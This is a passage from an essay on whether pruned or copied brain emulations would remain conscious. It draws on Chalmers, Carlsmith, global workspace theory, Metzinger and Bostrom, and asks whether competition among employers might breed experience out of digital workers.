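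Caplan doubts that simulated minds would be conscious. In his shorter Econlib (2016) post he asked, "why would mere simulations be conscious, anyway?" but gave no argument, and a reader asked what he thought computers lacked. Caplan also accused Hanson of only pretending to avoid the philosophy of mind. He noted that Hanson's book treats emulations as the reader's descendants and estimated that it spends about 2 percent of its length on biological humans. A truly undecided author, he argued, would have spent about half. Hanson replied in a later Econlib (2016) exchange that these were complaints about language and emphasis.

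Hanson is right that his predictions about wages and cities don't depend on the answer. But Caplan's doubt matters a great deal to anyone judging whether the scenario is good or bad, because if emulations feel nothing, a trillion of them could live in poverty without anyone being worse off.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's main argument for conscious emulations starts with an ordinary brain. Suppose engineers replace one of the lawyer's neurons with a tiny device that responds to signals exactly as the neuron did. The neighboring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and so does she. If someone asks whether she is conscious, she still says yes. The engineers then replace a second neuron, and a third, until her whole brain is artificial.

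Her experience must then vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron would take her from a full mental life to none. The same problem would arise if the crucial part were larger than a neuron, because engineers could replace that part in ten smaller steps.

If the lawyer's experience faded during the replacement, she might see only gray at the halfway point where she used to see red. But all her neurons or their substitutes would still work as before, so she would go on describing red sunsets and believing what she said. She would be rational, attentive and completely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that her experience most likely stays throughout.

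Her reports prove nothing by themselves, because she would say the same things whether or not the experience had gone. The argument rests instead on how strange it would be for a mind in perfect working order to be so mistaken about its own experience, and a convinced biological theorist can accept that strangeness.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more practical doubt in Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition* (the AI-generated transcript may contain errors). The rest of the brain may depend on so many properties of a neuron that no substitute could work. His example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Nobody could replace it with a different molecule without changing the rest of the cell, because the whole cell is built around it.

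Carlsmith doesn't think this makes biology special. He prefers to imagine someone who turns out to have a gold computer inside their skull. If the same program ran on a silver computer, it would produce the same thoughts and the same claims to be conscious, and no step in the program checks for gold. That is a good reason to think an emulation could move to new hardware without losing her experiences. But the argument assumes that the brain is a computer, which Carlsmith admits is an important further step.

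Critics often say that a simulated fire isn't hot, so a simulated mind needn't be conscious. Chalmers replies that some things do survive simulation. A simulated computer, for example, is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organization. His replacement argument is meant to show that the same is true of consciousness.

If it succeeds, it covers spurs as well, since they are complete copies.

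### Removing neurons instead of replacing them

Chalmers's conclusion holds only if each new part does the same job as the old one. He calls people with some artificial neurons "partial uploads", but nothing is missing from their brains. A partial emulation is very different because her employer has left out parts of her brain without replacing them.

Once that happens, the neighboring cells no longer receive the same signals, and the lawyer no longer thinks or acts exactly as before, so it would not be strange if her experience changed too. She might notice the change and complain that music sounds flat, or she might not notice it. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, a condition known as Anton syndrome. People can evidently be very wrong about their own experience when the damage extends to whatever they use to judge it.

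Suppose an employer deletes the lawyer's neurons one at a time. She is conscious at the start, if faithful emulations are conscious at all, and she is not conscious when no neurons remain. It still seems unlikely that deleting any single neuron would end her consciousness, so her experience probably fades as neurons are deleted. We can't use the argument that she would stay conscious during neuron replacement to work out when this happens.

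Replacing a brain region with cheaper software raises a similar problem, even if the lawyer's behavior doesn't change. A firm might swap everything she uses to read a lease for a program that gives the same answers by a different method. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. It could match a person's every answer, but hardly anyone thinks it would understand them. So it matters how finely a substitute copies the original. A program that matches each neuron preserves the organization that functionalists care about, but almost all of that organization may be lost if the program matches only the finished contract.

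### Which cuts would leave a shared workspace

Deciding whether a pruned mind is conscious requires a theory of what the brain does to produce experience. Bostrom and Shulman think a good theory should help explain why people believe they are conscious and talk about it. They therefore expect the truth to be close to a few theories that tie consciousness to particular mental functions. One of these is global workspace theory, which is fairly easy to apply to a mind with parts missing.

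The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. He thought that the brain contains many specialized processes, such as recognizing faces or planning a sentence, and that most of them run unconsciously and in parallel. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processes. When the lawyer consciously notices an odd clause, she can remember it, worry about it, mention it to a client and plan around it, because the processes behind these abilities all receive the same information.

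Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed a version of global workspace theory for the brain, in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast information. In an experiment published in 2005, Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene showed people words so soon after another target that people sometimes missed the words. The brain's electrical activity was at first much the same for seen and unseen words. It diverged after about 270 milliseconds, and only the seen words set off a further wave of activity across widely separated regions.

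The table applies the theory to some changes an employer might make to the lawyer. The results are untested inferences from the theory.

| Change | What happens to the workspace | Is she conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove her ear for music | It loses one source of information | Yes, but she gets less from music |
| Damp her desire or her sensitivity to insults | Some feelings rarely win the competition | Yes, with fewer distractions |
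| Stop her forming lasting memories | It still broadcasts from moment to moment | Yes, but she forgets the hour |
| Cut the long-range connections between regions | Specialized processes run but can't share results | Probably not |
| Keep only the part that recalls precedents | There is nothing to share results with | Probably not |

The first three changes match the cases of patients who remained clearly conscious after losing large parts of their brains. The fourth matches cases in which surgeons disconnected part of a patient's cortex and that part then showed sleep-like activity.

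Under global workspace theory, whether a pruned emulation is conscious depends on whether its workspace still functions, not on how many neurons remain. An employer could delete half of the neurons and leave the workspace intact, or destroy it by cutting a much smaller number of long connections.

Whether a firm would want to cut those connections depends on the job. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. Visual information still guides their hands without becoming available to the rest of their minds. An emulation that sorted satellite photographs might work similarly, with a direct route from the picture to the label and no workspace in between.

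A contract lawyer can't rely on fixed routes as easily, because nobody knows in advance which abilities she will need for the next lease. If any of 100 specialized processes might need to send information to any other, linking every pair would take 4,950 connections, while linking each one to a shared workspace would take 100. That gives her employer a reason to keep the workspace, but it doesn't guarantee that she would still be conscious, because AI systems already draft contracts and nobody has established whether they have experiences.

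There are also cases in between. A workspace that serves two processes is little more than a wire between them, and the theory doesn't specify how many it must serve. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that such questions have no hidden answer. If a computer pattern copies itself but has no metabolism, whether to call it alive is mostly a matter of definition. If consciousness is like that, then once an engineer knew everything about a heavily pruned lawyer, there would be no further fact about whether she was conscious. Carlsmith, like most people, finds this hard to believe about his own case.

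Workspace theory may be wrong. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which brought together supporters of rival theories, published a test on 256 people. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and the researchers mostly failed to find it. In other theories, consciousness depends on something else, such as whether a mind represents its own mental states or how the physical parts of its hardware affect one another.

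### Small worlds and broken ones

Tom West, a reader of Caplan's review on Econlib, thought employers would keep emulations' intellect and remove their self-awareness, so that nobody would need to motivate or fear them. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be removed without harming the rest. West replied that researchers with unlimited copies to experiment on would surely learn how to do it.

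A pruned mind might still be conscious even if it had lost its sense of self. In *Precis of Being No One*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes the simplest possible conscious experience as the presence of a world. This requires one coherent model of reality, which the system experiences as happening now and can't recognize as a model. It doesn't require a self. By this standard, an emulated photograph sorter who never thought about herself could still be conscious if she experienced a single coherent world, even one containing little besides photographs.

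A cut could also leave a mind conscious but no longer integrated. In an integrated mind, one subject's perception, memory, feeling and planning inform one another. If a firm severed some of these connections, the lawyer might feel dread without being able to connect it to anything she saw, or form a plan and not remember why. In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger warned that the first conscious machines would probably have many such deficits, and would experience them. He compared building them to deliberately creating disabled infants for research.

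That warning applies at least as well to the search for profitable cuts, since some of the failed versions might suffer in ways no human has. Metzinger (2025) quoted a warning that people could mass-produce artificial suffering in a form they would not recognize. Suffering might be especially hard to recognize in a pruned emulation whose employer had removed her speech to save hardware. She couldn't complain, and a firm that scored her only on photographs would have no reason to check whether she was suffering.

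### Fractions of an experience

So far the changes have affected what a worker experiences. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) is about how much experience there is when identical brains run. Suppose a firm runs the same copy of the lawyer on the same lease three times, in identical virtual offices, to catch hardware errors, and all three runs have exactly the same thoughts. Bostrom argued that there are three experiences, not one. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite and every possible brain state already exists somewhere, nobody could ever cause any pain.

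Bostrom imagined splitting a computer lengthwise, including its wires, to find out where one experience becomes two. Drawing an imaginary plane down the middle changes nothing. Sliding insulation along that plane creates two computers that can no longer affect each other, so he placed the second experience there. Moving the halves to different rooms makes no further difference.

He then considered duplicating only some of the parts. If every component has a twin but each pair's outputs immediately rejoin, there is still one experience, because a single component is too simple to have its own. A second experience appears only where the separate section is large enough to be conscious if it ran alone.

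This helps with pruning that removes spare parts. Suppose again that six modules help the lawyer recall a precedent and pool their results. On Bostrom's account, deleting three of them wouldn't halve her experience of remembering, unless the modules were large and independent enough to be conscious by themselves. An employer who removed only duplicates might therefore save a lot of hardware without changing her experience.

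Bostrom argued that experience can come in fractions. He considered a computer whose components each give the right output only 99 percent of the time, but which by luck runs its whole program correctly. He thought it would be arbitrary to name a level of reliability at which experience suddenly appears, so such a run might contain, say, 0.85 of an experience. A pain would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

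Employers would rarely produce such cases. The chance that 1,000 of these operations in a row are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and an emulation needs far more operations than that. Anyone running emulations on such hardware would have to correct the errors, which would make the system as a whole reliable again.

But the idea does weaken Chalmers's argument. If the amount of experience could shrink while its character stayed the same, the lawyer with half her neurons replaced would still see red and would not be mistaken about anything, but the amount of that experience would be smaller. Bostrom didn't conclude that artificial neurons would have this effect, only that Chalmers hadn't ruled it out.

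Bostrom and Shulman later distinguished the quantity of experience from its quality, which includes how much a mind is aware of at once. They contrast an alert human with a drowsy mouse. Pruning would mostly narrow what each worker is aware of, but it could also increase the number of workers. If pruning halves the hardware each lawyer needs, the same computers can run twice as many lawyers, who would together have twice as many hours of somewhat narrower experience. Pruning could therefore increase total consciousness, and total suffering if the workers' lives are bad.

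### A mind with nothing on it but work

Alexander doubted whether workers would be conscious if drugs and their reward centers kept them thinking only about the task. Hanson complained in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander couldn't see people focused on their work as human, conscious or of any moral value.

Hanson's complaint is a little unfair, since Alexander was describing people who could never think about anything else. But Hanson is right that focus doesn't remove experience. A surgeon absorbed in a difficult operation may forget about herself and her life and still see the artery clearly. In a 2006 brain-imaging experiment, Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach had people sort pictures and sounds at high speed. Regions that were active when the same people reflected on themselves became less active during the sorting, but the volunteers could obviously still see and hear.

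A 2010 study by Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert gives some idea of how much Alexander's drugs would change. They asked 2,250 adults at random moments what they were thinking about, and 47 percent of the time it was something other than what they were doing. An employer who abolished mind-wandering would therefore replace nearly half of a typical person's waking thoughts. The lawyer would still be thinking during that time, but about leases. She might even enjoy her day more, since people in the survey were less happy when their minds wandered.

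There is a better argument for Alexander's conclusion. With enough practice, people do some tasks without much awareness, as when a driver arrives home and can't recall the route. Normally they think about other things in the meantime. If an employer gave a worker a completely routine task and also stopped her mind from wandering, she might be conscious of very little. This could happen to someone who labels photographs all day, but it is much less likely for a lawyer, who keeps meeting clauses she hasn't seen before.

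Alexander also weakened his own point when he wrote in his *Book Review* that if employers used the reward controls generously, the result would be a milder version of turning everything into hedonium, an imagined material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. That comparison makes sense only if the workers feel the pleasure.

His worry is much stronger if he grants that pruned minds are conscious. Suppose the lawyer is conscious, enjoys every lease she works on, and wants nothing else. She has no friends she would miss and no curiosity about anything outside the contract. Most people would think she had lost a great deal, and no theory of consciousness could reassure them, because they object to the kind of experience she has.

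Alexander makes a similar point about Land's economy of machines making things for other machines. A battery company today may care only about profit, but its batteries end up in a car that somebody uses to drive a child to soccer practice. He called an economy with no such person at the end of the supply chain "utterly pointless". Filling it with contented workers who want only to make batteries would add some pleasure, but the batteries still wouldn't serve a purpose like getting a child to soccer practice.

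Hanson asks readers who dislike the emulation era to consider it first from its residents' point of view, including what they enjoy and take pride in. This is good advice about emulations who merely have unusual values, but it is less persuasive when an employer has chosen those values, because an altered worker would approve of almost any life she had been designed to like. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give a digital mind particular motives, but they warn that consent is a poor safeguard when somebody has engineered it.

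Alexander concedes that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to workers who are truly happy. His case depends on valuing love, play and curiosity for more than the pleasure they bring. Many people do value them that way, and for them an economy of conscious minds that lacked these things could still be a terrible loss.

### Would competition keep experience?

An employer can't select against consciousness directly, because nobody has what Chalmers calls a "consciousness meter". A firm that tests a thousand altered lawyers can judge only the contracts they write. Consciousness would disappear as a side effect if whatever produces it cost more in hardware than it was worth to the firm. If workspace theorists are right, firms have a reason to keep it in emulations whose jobs use many abilities at once, but little reason to keep it in those that do narrow jobs.

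Carlsmith worries about what happens when competition continues for a very long time. He told Forethought that a company might cut its workers' vacations to the minimum that keeps them productive, then abolish vacations once it could build digital minds that don't need them. Joy, love, beauty and consciousness could all be eliminated in the same way, because anything that doesn't help a competitor win puts it at a disadvantage. He expects the eventual winners to be extremely intelligent and to have remarkable technology, but thinks they might not be conscious.

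This is close to Bostrom's worry about a civilization with nobody to benefit, and it depends on the same unproven premise that unconscious minds can do the work at least as well as conscious ones. Carlsmith adds that intelligence may not solve the problem. Even if very clever minds could work out what is good and wanted to pursue it, minds that wanted it slightly less might have an advantage, and enough rounds of selection would favor them.

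People could try to prevent this by agreeing to limit competition, for instance by banning certain cuts. Carlsmith thinks some limits may be necessary, but the ones that would work disturb him, because they could also freeze a society in its present state. Inspectors enforcing such a ban would need to know which cuts end experience, and the theories conflict on that point.

They would also need the public to care. Carlsmith fears that people will worry about the charming AI systems they talk to and ignore those that work out of sight, much as they care more about dogs than chickens. People could treat emulations the same way. Clients would get to know the lawyer who has lunch with them, but they would probably never meet her spurs and might not even know that a photograph sorter made from her brain existed.
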